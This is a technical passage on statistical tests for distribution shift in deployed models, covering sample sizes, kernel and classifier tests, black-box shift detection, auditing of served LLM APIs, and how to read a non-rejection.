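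The first obstacle is that the sample may contain no cases of the new kind. If they make up 1% of deployment, the probability that 200 cases include none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.13. For a 95% chance of at least one, the developer needs about 300 cases. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* states that if no adverse event occurs among n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. By this rule, to rule out a new kind of case that makes up 0.1% of deployment, the developer needs 3,000 cases without one. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

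A test may not reject even if the sample contains such a case. Suppose the developer labels each case as an old or a new kind, with 200 cases in each sample, and compares the counts. If the distributions were identical, each case of a new kind would be about equally likely to appear in either sample. Five such cases, all in the deployment sample, would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. The developer needs six to get below 0.05, and a sample of 200 contains six or more less than 2% of the time. For 80% power, the developer needs about 800 cases in each sample.

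A person reading the log, or an automatic outlier detector, might spot the first ticket in a new language. But outlier detectors don't help when a known subgroup merely becomes more common, because no single case then looks unusual (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*).

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does worse than a comparison of counts because it doesn't use information about which cases are new. If new cases make up 1% of deployment, they can move the cumulative distribution by at most 0.01 at any point, and the critical gap gets that small only at about 37,000 cases a side. Huang (2020) proves a general version of this in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*. In his model, a fraction ε of one sample comes from a copy of the original distribution shifted upward. When ε shrinks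 faster than 1/√n (which is 1% at 10,000 cases) as the sample grows, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has no power beyond its false-alarm rate.

Other statistics can detect much smaller shifts than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can. The tail-run test, which Huang analyzes, pools the scores, sorts them from highest to lowest, and counts the deployment scores that come before the first calibration score. Suppose each side has 10,000 cases, and 16 deployment cases score higher than every calibration case. If the distributions were identical, a run that long would have a probability of about 1 in 65,000. Those 16 cases change the cumulative distribution by 0.0016, far below the Kolmogorov-Smirnov critical gap of 0.019.

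The tail-run test is weaker when the new scores are high but mixed in with the highest calibration scores. For this case, Huang proposes a two-sample *higher criticism* test, which divides the gap at each point by its standard deviation, so that small gaps in the tail count. He shows that, in large samples from a standard family of distributions, it can detect essentially any shift that the best possible test could. Some shifts are still too small, and affect too small a fraction of cases, for any test to detect. Without true outcomes, a developer could run the test only on a substitute for the scores, such as the model's confidence, but a model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar cases.

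Experiments on images show the same difficulty with less extreme fractions. Rabanser and colleagues applied various shifts to 10%, 50% or all of the images in a deployment sample, then ran a set of Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on a classifier's output probabilities. With 200 deployment images, the tests detected 70% of the shifts that affected every image and 28% of the shifts that affected 10% of images. Even with 10,000 deployment images, they detected only 66% of the shifts that affected 10% of images.

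### Trivial differences in large logs

Two real datasets almost never have exactly the same distribution, so when a developer has millions of logged cases, an equality test will reject for any difference it can detect, however small.

A shift of 0.005 standard deviations raises the failure rate from 10% to 10.09%, which no one would care about. With a million cases on each side, the z-test rejects equality 94% of the time. If the developer instead draws 200 cases at random from each log, the test finds no difference 95% of the time. The shift is the same in both comparisons, so the result depends on how much data the developer chose to use.

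Rabanser and colleagues found a real shift in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The split between its training and test images is supposed to be random, but the tests rejected the hypothesis that the two sets have the same distribution. Many of the images that looked most out of place were sixes, and the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right on average. A direct comparison of the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers checked for harm by measuring a classifier's accuracy on the images that looked most unlike the training set, and concluded that the shift was harmless. They got a similar result with two samples of photographs showing objects on a turntable from opposite sides. The tests easily told the samples apart, but the classifier did just as well on both.

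A rejection is also poor evidence about coverage, because it shows only that the distributions differ. A developer with a large log could have assumed that without a test.

### Clustered and time-dependent data

All the figures so far assume independent cases, as do most of the 118 methods that Stolte and colleagues review. Cases in deployment logs are rarely independent, because one customer sends many tickets and a problem on Monday produces similar tickets all week.

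Suppose each sample of 200 tickets comes from 20 customers with ten tickets each, and the scores of two tickets from the same customer have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average score is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be for independent tickets, so the 200 tickets estimate the average only as precisely as 54 independent ones would. A z-test that assumes independence raises a false alarm 31% of the time instead of 5%. It rejects 53% of the time when scores really have shifted by 0.2, so its result is weak evidence either way. Correcting the standard error brings the false alarm rate back to 5% but reduces power against the shift to 18%.

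Dependence over time has the same effect. In *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*, Lanzante (2021) simulated series in which each value depends partly on the one before, and applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test as if the values were independent. At degrees of dependence that he considers common in physical data, such as daily temperatures, the false positive rate reached about 30% to 50%. On real daily temperatures from Central Park in New York, it was about 25%.

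A common correction for autocorrelation replaces the sample size n with an effective sample size, n(1−r)/(1+r), where r is the correlation between successive values. If r is 0.6, 200 cases count as 50. Lanzante found that this overcorrects. On the Central Park data, it missed a significant difference in about 15% of comparisons. He recommends taking critical values from simulations that include the dependence, though their accuracy depends on how well the simulations model it.

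An analyst can also shuffle or resample whole groups, as Mohamed and colleagues did with videos. For the tickets, this means shuffling 40 customers and keeping each one's tickets together. For a time series, the groups are blocks of consecutive observations that must be long enough to contain most of the dependence. *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test* (2025) applies this to the related problem of testing whether one series fits a given family of distributions, using series of 100 to 800 observations. How close the p-values came to their correct distribution depended on the length of the series and the strength of the dependence, so grouping doesn't guarantee the 5% level in short logs.

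### Testing many features

A case usually has many features, and a developer may run one test for each. With 20 independent features and a 5% level for each test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests raises an alarm only if its p-value is 0.0025 or lower. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the features depend on one another. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with this correction as one of its baselines. Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction because they couldn't assume anything about how their tests were related.

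Correcting for multiple tests reduces power. If one of 20 features shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, a corrected z-test on that feature with 393 cases a side detects the shift 41% of the time, down from 80% without the correction. Restoring 80% power takes about 750 cases a side. The critical Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for 200 cases a side rises from 0.136 to 0.183. The number of cases needed grows slowly as more features are tested. With 784 features, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the z-test needs about 1,170 cases a side. Testing a few features chosen in advance for their effect on the failure rate takes fewer cases than testing everything in the log at the same power.

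The correction also means that permutation tests need more shuffles. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. That is low enough for a single test at the 5% level, but a test that must reach 0.0025 could never reject, whatever the data. Reaching 0.0025 requires at least 399 shuffles.

Koch and colleagues applied separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to the outputs of a model that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal images. With samples of up to 500 images, the tests did well at detecting a shift to only patients with other illnesses. They missed a change in the balance of men and women, and a shift to only Latin American patients, who were already the largest group in the original data. Only a classifier trained on 30,000 images to tell the two samples apart detected the change in the balance of men and women, and it did so 79% of the time.

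Testing each feature separately cannot detect some shifts, however large the sample. Suppose a support system logs the length of each ticket and the age of the customer's account, and the two are independent in calibration. In deployment, the long tickets all come from new accounts, but the overall distributions of length and age are unchanged. Each test then compares two identical distributions, even though the system may be failing on long tickets from new accounts. Detecting this shift requires a test that compares the features jointly, such as one based on the MMD or a trained classifier.

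## Tests on high-dimensional data and learned features

Of the two standard joint tests, one compares similarities between cases and the other trains a classifier to tell the samples apart. Both work on text and images once each case is converted to a list of numbers, and the choice of numbers limits what either test can detect.

### The kernel test

The MMD, introduced above as a largest difference in averages over a class of smooth functions, also has a formula in terms of pairs of cases. The usual kernel is Gaussian:

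k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2γ²)

It equals 1 when two cases coincide and falls toward 0 once they are much further apart than the width γ. The estimate from two samples is

MMD² ≈ A + B − 2C

where A is the average similarity between two different calibration cases, B is the same for two deployment cases, and C is the average similarity between a calibration case and a deployment case. If the distributions are the same, A, B and C have the same expected value, so the estimate is zero on average. With a Gaussian kernel the true MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

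The threshold comes from a permutation test, as in the previous section. The analyst needs to compute each pair's similarity only once, because a shuffle changes which of the three averages a pair belongs to but not how similar the two cases are.

The width γ strongly affects how often the test detects a difference. A common default, the median heuristic, sets it to the median distance between pooled cases. In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026) tried this default on Blob, a two-dimensional benchmark in which both samples form the same clusters but the clusters have different shapes. With 360 cases in each sample, it rejected 5.5% of the time, about as often as it would if there were no difference. A test that combines many widths rejected 93.5% of the time on the same data. The median distance is roughly the distance between clusters, so a kernel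 of that width blurs their shapes. In theory the default kernel would also detect this difference with enough data, but 360 cases per sample were too few.

### The classifier test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analyze a test that needs no kernel:

1. Label every calibration case 0 and every deployment case 1.
2. Shuffle the cases and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
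3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare this with chance. If the distributions are identical, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√N), where N is the number of held-out cases.

With 200 held-out cases, the test rejects at the 5% level when accuracy exceeds about 55.8%.

With equal numbers of cases from each side, a classifier's accuracy can be at most 1/2 plus half the total variation distance. In the running case the distance is 0.080, so even the best possible classifier, given the scores themselves, is right only 54.0% of the time. If a developer has 200 cases a side and holds out half of them, the test detects the shift 30% of the time by Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, compared with 52% for the z-test on all the cases. For 80% power, the classifier test needs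 about 970 cases a side, assuming training finds the best possible classifier, while the z-test needs 393.

An accuracy of 60% is therefore evidence that the total variation distance is at least about 0.2. An accuracy of 50% doesn't put an upper limit on the distance, because the classifier may have failed to learn a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training cases, which leaves fewer for the test.

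### Why power falls with dimension

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) found that kernel tests lost power as dimension grew when the Kullback-Leibler divergence was held fixed, for example by shifting one coordinate and adding others that don't change. This happened for every kernel width tried. The paper traces part of statisticians' earlier belief that kernel tests work well in high dimensions to the choice of simulations. If the means of two normal distributions differ by 1 in every coordinate, each added coordinate makes the distributions easier to tell apart, and power holds up.

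Their calculation explains the fall. For normal distributions with standard deviation σ whose means are a distance Δ apart in d dimensions, and a width near the median distance,

MMD² ≈ Δ² / (e σ² (d + 2))

so it shrinks in proportion to 1/d, although the divergence stays at Δ²/2σ². The random variation in the estimate shrinks too, but only like 1/√d, so the signal sinks into the noise. Other widths do no better here, and widths well below the median make the MMD shrink exponentially.

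Suppose one of d independent, standard normal features shifts by 0.2 and the others don't change. With the median width, the kernel test is then nearly equivalent to comparing the two samples' average vectors, and a standard formula gives the power of that comparison.

| Number of features | Power with 393 cases a side |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 7% |

With 100 features, the kernel test needs about 2,000 cases in each sample to get back to 80% power. Separate z-tests with a Bonferroni correction need only about 930, because the whole shift is in one feature. If a shift with the same divergence is spread evenly over all 100 features, the kernel test still has about 80% power with 2,000 cases in each sample, but the separate tests detect the shift only 20% of the time.

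Extra features help when a shift changes many of them at once, as a new camera or a new customer base sometimes does. A comparison at fixed divergence leaves out this benefit. But a coverage claim depends on the change in the failure rate, and logging another 900 irrelevant features makes that change harder to detect without making it any larger.

*A nonparametric two-sample test using a parametric integral probability metric* (2026) reports that, for one simulated shift and 200 cases in total, the power of an MMD test fell from 62% in 256 dimensions to 45% in 512. The power of the paper's proposed test fell from 64% to 46%.

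### What newer tests gain

Newer tests mostly improve on the default kernel by combining several kernels or learning one. A *deep kernel* measures similarity between the outputs of a neural network. The analyst trains the network on part of the data to make the test as powerful as possible, which leaves only the rest for testing, as with the classifier test. MMD-FUSE combines a set of kernels and calibrates them together by permutation, so it needs no split. English and colleagues propose a test that also uses every case and constructs a noisy path from one sample to the other. If the distributions are equal, the path looks the same in both directions, so the test measures how much the two directions differ.

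They compared these tests on MNIST digits with 200 images a side and five alternatives of increasing difficulty.

| Test | Easiest shift | Middle shift | Hardest shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMD, median width | 25% | 8% | 7% |
| MMD, width chosen on half the data | 42% | 9% | 5% |
| Random-forest classifier test | 97% | 43% | 9% |
| MMD-FUSE | 100% | 62% | 10% |
| English and colleagues | 100% | 77% | 12% |

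The gains are large for the easier shifts, but on the hardest shift the best test is only a little better than rejecting at random. With 200 images, the median-width test misses even the easiest shift three times out of four, so passing it gives a developer little evidence that the data haven't shifted.

CIFAR-10.1 is a set of images that researchers collected to reproduce CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* that a classifier test based on accuracy told the two sets apart 40% of the time, compared with 83% for a deep kernel test and 99.8% for the best of their own tests. They also compared real CIFAR-10 images with the output of four image generators, using 1,000 images in each sample. The deep kernel test detected the difference 8% to 28% of the time, depending on the generator. The best test for each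 generator detected it 32%, 36%, 40% and 79% of the time.

The setup of a test also affects its power. *DUAL* (2025) combines kernels on raw inputs with kernels on learned features, and finds that starting from randomly chosen kernels noticeably lowers the power of its own test and two competing tests. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) finds that a test gains power by using all of the larger sample instead of trimming it to match the smaller one. This helps developers who have many calibration cases and few deployment cases, although the gain has a limit, as it does with the z-test.

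### Learned features

An analyst can also use a network trained for another purpose and run a simple test on its output. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) describes such a test for biomedical images. The network converts each image into a vector once, the test statistic is the difference between the two samples' average vectors, and permutation sets the threshold. This test takes little compute and controls false alarms, but it detects only shifts that change the average feature vector.

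For text, the equivalent is an embedding model, which maps each text to a vector that reflects its meaning. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) applied kernel tests to texts embedded with a Qwen3 model. On oncology notes, with a sample size of 1,500, the power was 83% and the false-alarm rate was about 6%. A simple Gaussian kernel did as well as a learned one, probably because the embedding already captured the useful features.

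A test's power depends on whether the embedding contains the information that changed. *Embedded Conditional Independence Tests for Large Language Model Generated Text* (2026) studies the similar problem of whether a text and an outcome are still related after accounting for another text. In one simulation, the researchers used a particular embedding to generate the relationship. With 5,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome, tests that included this embedding had power between 55% and 97%, and tests without it had similar or lower power. A developer rarely knows which embedding contains the information that determines the failure rate.

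### Black-box shift detection

The deployed model's output can also serve as features. *Black-box shift detection*, which Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018, runs a two-sample test on a classifier's predictions instead of its inputs. They designed it for label shift, a change in the mix of outcomes.

For example, suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of billing tickets and mislabels 30% of technical tickets as billing. If half the tickets are about billing, it labels 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% of all tickets as billing. If the true share rises to 70%, it labels 65% as billing. The classifier makes many mistakes, but the share it labels as billing still changes with the mix. The method fails if the classifier is equally likely to label billing and technical tickets as billing, because then the mix doesn't affect the predictions. With more classes, the method requires the matrix of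 how often the classifier predicts each class, given each true class, to be invertible.

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether this works for other kinds of shift too. They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and then altered the test images in ten ways, including random noise, rotation and zoom, small adversarial changes, and removing images of one class. They drew between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered set and compared several sets of features:

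- the raw pixels
- 32 numbers per image from principal components analysis, which keeps the directions in which images vary most
- 32 numbers from a random projection
- 32 numbers from an *encoder*, the half of a network that compresses an image so that the other half can reconstruct it, both trained and untrained
- the class probabilities of an ordinary image classifier

"Failing Loudly" compares shift-detection methods that apply either a kernel test or separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction to each representation of the data. It also evaluates a classifier test. The most successful combination was black-box shift detection with a separate test on each class probability.

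| Share of simulated shifts detected | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class probabilities, all shifts | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Class probabilities, small shifts only | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Class probabilities, large shifts only | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier test | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The kernel test did best with features from the untrained encoder, reaching 43% at 100 images and 61% at 1,000. The researchers did not run the kernel test on larger samples because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. They were surprised that separate tests did about as well as joint ones despite the correction.

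These figures are averages over the shifts the researchers chose to simulate, so 79% is not the power against any particular shift. With 10,000 images, black-box detection caught large noise every time and small noise 10% of the time. A missed shift may do no harm if it doesn't change the classifier's output. Some of the detected shifts were also harmless, such as the difference between the standard MNIST training and test images.

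The study is now mostly of historical interest, and the classifier and kernel tests of 2026 are better than the ones it used. But its practical advice, to test the output of the model one already has, is still easy to follow. Results on medical images have been mixed since then. The tests that Koch and colleagues ran on the outputs of an eye-disease model missed some shifts (described earlier), but black-box detection did much better on tissue slides from other hospitals (discussed below).

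### What features lose

If two input distributions are equal, the distributions of features computed from them are equal too. The reverse doesn't hold, because many inputs can share the same features. The total variation distance between the feature distributions is at most the distance between the input distributions, and it can be zero even when the input distributions don't overlap.

For a given feature map, it is easy to construct a shift that leaves the features unchanged. If principal components analysis reduces the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to 32 numbers, one can change the image in 752 independent directions, within the allowed range of pixel values, without affecting any of the 32. For text, suppose the features of a ticket are the average of its word vectors. Then "the refund was approved, not denied" and "the refund was denied, not approved" have identical features. If the first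 sentence is common in calibration and the second replaces it in deployment, no test on these features can detect the change, whatever the sample size.

A shift can matter as much as the one in the running case without changing the distribution of the model's class probabilities. Suppose a model's prediction sets miss the true answer for 10% of calibration cases. In deployment, a new kind of case replaces a random 10% of the old ones. The model's probabilities have the same distribution on the new cases as on the old, but its prediction sets miss the true answer for half of the new ones. The overall failure rate rises to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%. Because the distribution of probabilities is unchanged, black-box shift detection raises an alarm at most 5% of the time, as it would with no shift.

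Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are trivial to construct, but argue that shifts like this may be extremely unlikely without an adversary. They don't present their method as a defence against attacks.

Two natural distributions are very unlikely to match exactly in every feature, but a test on a finite sample can still miss the difference. Suppose a tenth of deployment cases are new, and the model's probabilities on them have a total variation distance of 0.2 from its probabilities on the old cases. The distance between the overall distributions of probabilities is then 0.02. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs about 9,200 cases in each sample to detect a gap of that size even half the time.

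Training determines which information the features lose. Developers train an image classifier to give the same answer whatever the background or lighting, so its output retains little about either. This is useful as long as the background is irrelevant. But if the model is wrong on some new background, its output may provide the least evidence of the change.

So the experiments support the reply for broad changes such as blur, noise or a new scanner. The reply is much weaker for a small group of cases on which the model is confidently wrong, and it doesn't apply where somebody benefits from hiding the change.

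### Shifts that no unlabelled data can reveal

In all these examples the inputs changed, so a test on the raw inputs could in principle have detected the shift. Under concept shift, where only the outcomes given the inputs change, such as after a new refund rule, no test can detect the shift without deployment labels. Such a test can use only the calibration data, the deployment inputs and perhaps some random numbers, and these have the same joint distribution as they would with no shift. The test therefore rejects with the same probability, at most 5%, whether or not the shift has occurred.

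The argument applies to every test in this section that uses only the inputs or quantities computed from them (embeddings, confidence values or model outputs). At any sample size, a test with a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% has exactly 5% power against every concept shift.

Unlabelled data can reveal a change in the inputs, but not its cause. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, state that covariate shift is the only kind of shift that unlabelled data can reveal, but label shift usually changes the inputs too. If a hospital's X-rays begin to show more cloudy patches, more patients may have pneumonia or a new scanner may be producing artefacts. The images could be identical in both cases, even though the failure rates are very different.

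A developer who has true outcomes can measure the failure rate directly. If the rate was 10% in calibration, a one-sided test on about 390 labelled deployment cases detects a rise to 14% with 80% power, whatever caused the rise. Rabanser and colleagues check for harm by measuring the model's accuracy only on the most unusual cases, and found that this required labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the sample. Their method is a sensible way to find out whether a visible shift does harm, but it does not estimate the overall failure rate or check ordinary-looking cases whose correct answers have changed.

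### Tests aimed at harmful shift

Many input shifts do no harm, so Ginsberg and colleagues designed the *Detectron* test to respond only to shifts that could affect the model's predictions. If the training data determine the right answers for the new inputs, any models that fit the training data well should give roughly the same answers on those inputs. The test therefore searches for models that fit the training data well but disagree on the new inputs.

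1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed one. Reward it for correct answers on the training data and for disagreeing with the deployed model on the unlabelled deployment sample.
2. Set the second reward so low that disagreeing on the entire deployment sample is worth less than getting one more training case right.
3. Remove the deployment cases on which the new classifier disagrees, and train another on the rest. Stop after at most five.
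4. Compute the share of deployment cases on which at least one classifier disagreed.
5. Repeat the procedure on 100 samples of the same size from the original distribution, and raise an alarm if the deployment share exceeds the 95th percentile of the shares from those samples.

A second version replaces the share in step 4 with the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions, which measures their combined uncertainty.

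Ginsberg and colleagues tried the test on three shifts that reduce accuracy: from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, between tissue slides from different hospitals in the Camelyon17 cancer dataset, and between heart disease records from different international sources. The table gives the detection rates with 10 and 50 deployment cases.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
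| Detectron, entropy version | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% | 45%, 100% |
| Black-box shift detection | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% | 13%, 46% |
| Classifier test | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% | 15%, 98% |
| Deep-kernel MMD | 24%, 5% | 42%, 69% | 9%, 27% |

These results are strong for such small samples. Like other learned tests, the deep kernel can't learn much from a few dozen cases. The Detectron avoids this problem by starting from a model already trained for the task, and by using every deployment case both to train the classifiers and to compute the statistic. The drawback is computing time, because the developer has to train many classifiers.

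The detection rate of 97% with ten slides mostly reflects how different the hospitals are. With ten cases in each sample, the z-test would detect the running case's shift of 0.2 only about 7% of the time. All three benchmarks involve a drop in accuracy, so they can't be used to estimate how often the Detectron raises an alarm over a harmless shift.

Low disagreement does not imply low error, because similar models can all make the same mistake on new cases. If every classifier learned the 30-day refund rule from the same data, nothing in that data would lead any of them to answer differently after the rule changes. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that the test may miss harmful shifts if the deployed model comes from too limited a class of functions, since similar models may then be unable to disagree. When Detectron does not flag a shift, it has found no unusual room for disagreement, but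 the failure rate could still be high.

### Is the served model the calibrated one?

The company that runs a language model can cause a shift. Many developers send their requests to an outside provider through an API that returns only text. If the provider replaces the model or compresses it to save money, the scores may change even though the questions stay the same.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to check whether an API's completions come from the same distribution as those of a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends a fixed set of prompts to both and compares the completions with a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test. The kernel gives two completions a similarity of zero if they answer different prompts. Otherwise, it counts the positions at which their tokens (words or pieces of words) match.

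In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. When the researchers substituted a different model, the test detected the change every time, except for pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. In the summer of 2024, they audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights that Meta had published.

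Like the feature maps above, the kernel can't detect some differences between distributions. It uses only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the real model splits its answers evenly between "yes, eligible" and "no, ineligible", while the substitute splits its answers evenly between "yes, ineligible" and "no, eligible". Each word is equally common at each position in both, so the MMD is zero, although every answer from the substitute contradicts itself. Gao and colleagues note that a zero distance under this kernel doesn't imply that the distributions are equal. They chose it because kernels that can detect every difference need far more data.

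The distance between two endpoints is also a weak guide to the failure rate. On a programming benchmark, it explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. The test result depends on the prompts too. One provider's version of Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on programming problems and general instructions. The calibration prompts are the natural choice for testing a calibration claim.

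Later work examines providers who try to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider who recognizes benchmark questions and sends only those to the real model, or who mixes answers from two models at random. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes an audit that requests one completion per prompt and uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the evaluated samples.

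*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports the least favourable evidence. Honest providers also change a model's output when they adjust how randomly it samples, discourage repetition or add a default system prompt, so an auditor who wants to accuse only dishonest providers has to raise the test's threshold until all these variations pass. The company did this with 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, then simulated a provider who sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, and gave each test 200 requests. Neither Gao and colleagues' test nor the rank-based test detected the substitution at all.

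Those results came from adapted versions of the tests, run by a company with a competing test to promote. The main comparison gave Gao and colleagues' test only two completions per prompt, but a separate check with ten per prompt also found zero power, even when the cheaper model answered a quarter of the requests.

The company's own method scores how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for the randomness of the batch, and counts the answers whose scores are still extreme. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false-alarm rates of at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that served the claimed model. It never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

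Substituting another model on 10% of requests can raise the failure rate noticeably. If the calibrated model fails on 10% of the requests it handles and the substitute fails on 50% of its own, the overall failure rate is again 14%.

To check a coverage claim, an auditor should compare the served model with the exact configuration used in calibration, rather than with a wide range of legitimate configurations. A provider may have a legitimate reason to change the sampling temperature or add a system prompt, but the developer calibrated the threshold on the old settings, so the failure rate may have changed. Comparing against the exact configuration makes the test more sensitive, but also more likely to reject over harmless changes. Even a perfect test of the served model can't show whether customers have started to ask different questions, because it only compares answers to prompts that the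 auditor chose.

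## What it shows when a test finds no difference

Suppose a developer has tested the right quantity on a representative sample, and the test has not rejected equality. The usual argument then runs:

1. If the calibration and deployment distributions were identical, the test would probably not reject.
2. The test did not reject.
3. So the distributions are identical, or close enough.

The first two statements can be true and the third false, because a test may be unlikely to reject even when the distributions differ. In the running case with 100 cases a side, a z-test on the scores does not reject 95% of the time if nothing has shifted, and 71% of the time if every score has risen by 0.2 standard deviations. The developer should therefore expect no rejection either way. *To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Compatibility Descriptions of Statistics* (2019) recommends reading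 such a result only as showing that the chosen procedure did not detect a violation, which may still exist.

### Absence of evidence

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, gave the classic warning against concluding that there is no difference because a test found none. Medical researchers often called a randomized trial "negative" if it found no significant difference between treatments. Altman and Bland objected that the word implies the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show that there is one.

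Their main example is a trial that compared the drug octreotide with injections into the vein as treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. With so few, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

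Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect can do harm. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, only five found a significant effect. When researchers pooled all 24, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland say the non-significant trials long delayed doctors' recognition of the treatment's value.

Scientists still treat non-significant results as evidence against an effect. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticizes a study of wild salmon for rejecting three hypotheses about the drawbacks of fighting off viruses because its results were not significant. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, tells biologists that conventional p-values can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but not for it.

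### The likelihood ratio

Halsey's rule is a safe habit, but it goes too far. As long as a test's power exceeds its level, a pass is more likely without a shift than with one, so it has to be at least slight evidence of no shift. Tijmstra (2018), in *Why checking model assumptions using null hypothesis significance tests does not suffice*, works out how much. Without a shift, the test passes the deployment with probability 1 − level. With a stated shift, it does so with probability 1 − power. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of "no shift" against that shift by

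(1 − level) / (1 − power)

| Cases per side | Power against a shift of 0.2 | Likelihood ratio after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29% | 1.3 |
| 200 | 52% | 2.0 |
| 393 | 80% | 4.75 |
| 650 | 95% | 19 |

If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of no shift should be 57% after the test finds no difference with 100 cases in each sample, 83% with 393 and 95% with 650. The octreotide trial had a power of 5%, so at the usual 5% significance level the ratio is exactly 1. A non-significant result was equally likely whether or not the difference existed, so non-significance alone was no evidence for either.

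The ratio always refers to a particular shift. With the same 100 cases a side, a pass favors no shift over a shift of 0.5, which would more than double the failure rate, by about 16 to 1. It favors no shift over a shift of 0.1, which would raise the failure rate from 10% to about 12%, by only 1.07 to 1. So passing a small test can be good evidence against a severe loss of coverage but almost no evidence against a moderate one. Mohamed and colleagues don't report their test's power against a two-point loss of coverage, so a reader can't calculate the ratio for their video pools.

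*Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* looked at 43 null results from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied widely, and larger samples generally gave stronger evidence.

The distributions are never exactly equal, but the numbers hardly change if "no shift" is replaced with "a negligible shift". If scores rise by 0.02 standard deviations, the test with 100 cases a side passes the deployment 94.8% of the time instead of 95%. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, say that a non-rejection gives no probabilistic guarantee that two distributions are equal. They are right, because the ratio only multiplies odds that the developer has to get from somewhere else.

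### Power planned in advance

Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of the modern theory of hypothesis tests, thought that when a test fails to reject a hypothesis, the researcher may treat the departure that matters as absent if the test had a high chance of detecting it (discussed in Mayo and Spanos, 2006). If the test had little chance of detecting that departure, its failure to reject confirms nothing.

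The psychologist Jacob Cohen made this into a rule for planning studies. The researcher chooses a sample large enough to give the test 95% power against a given departure. If the test then doesn't reject, the researcher concludes that the true departure is smaller, with a 5% risk of error. In the running case, a developer who tested 650 cases in each sample and found no significant difference would conclude that scores had risen by less than 0.2.

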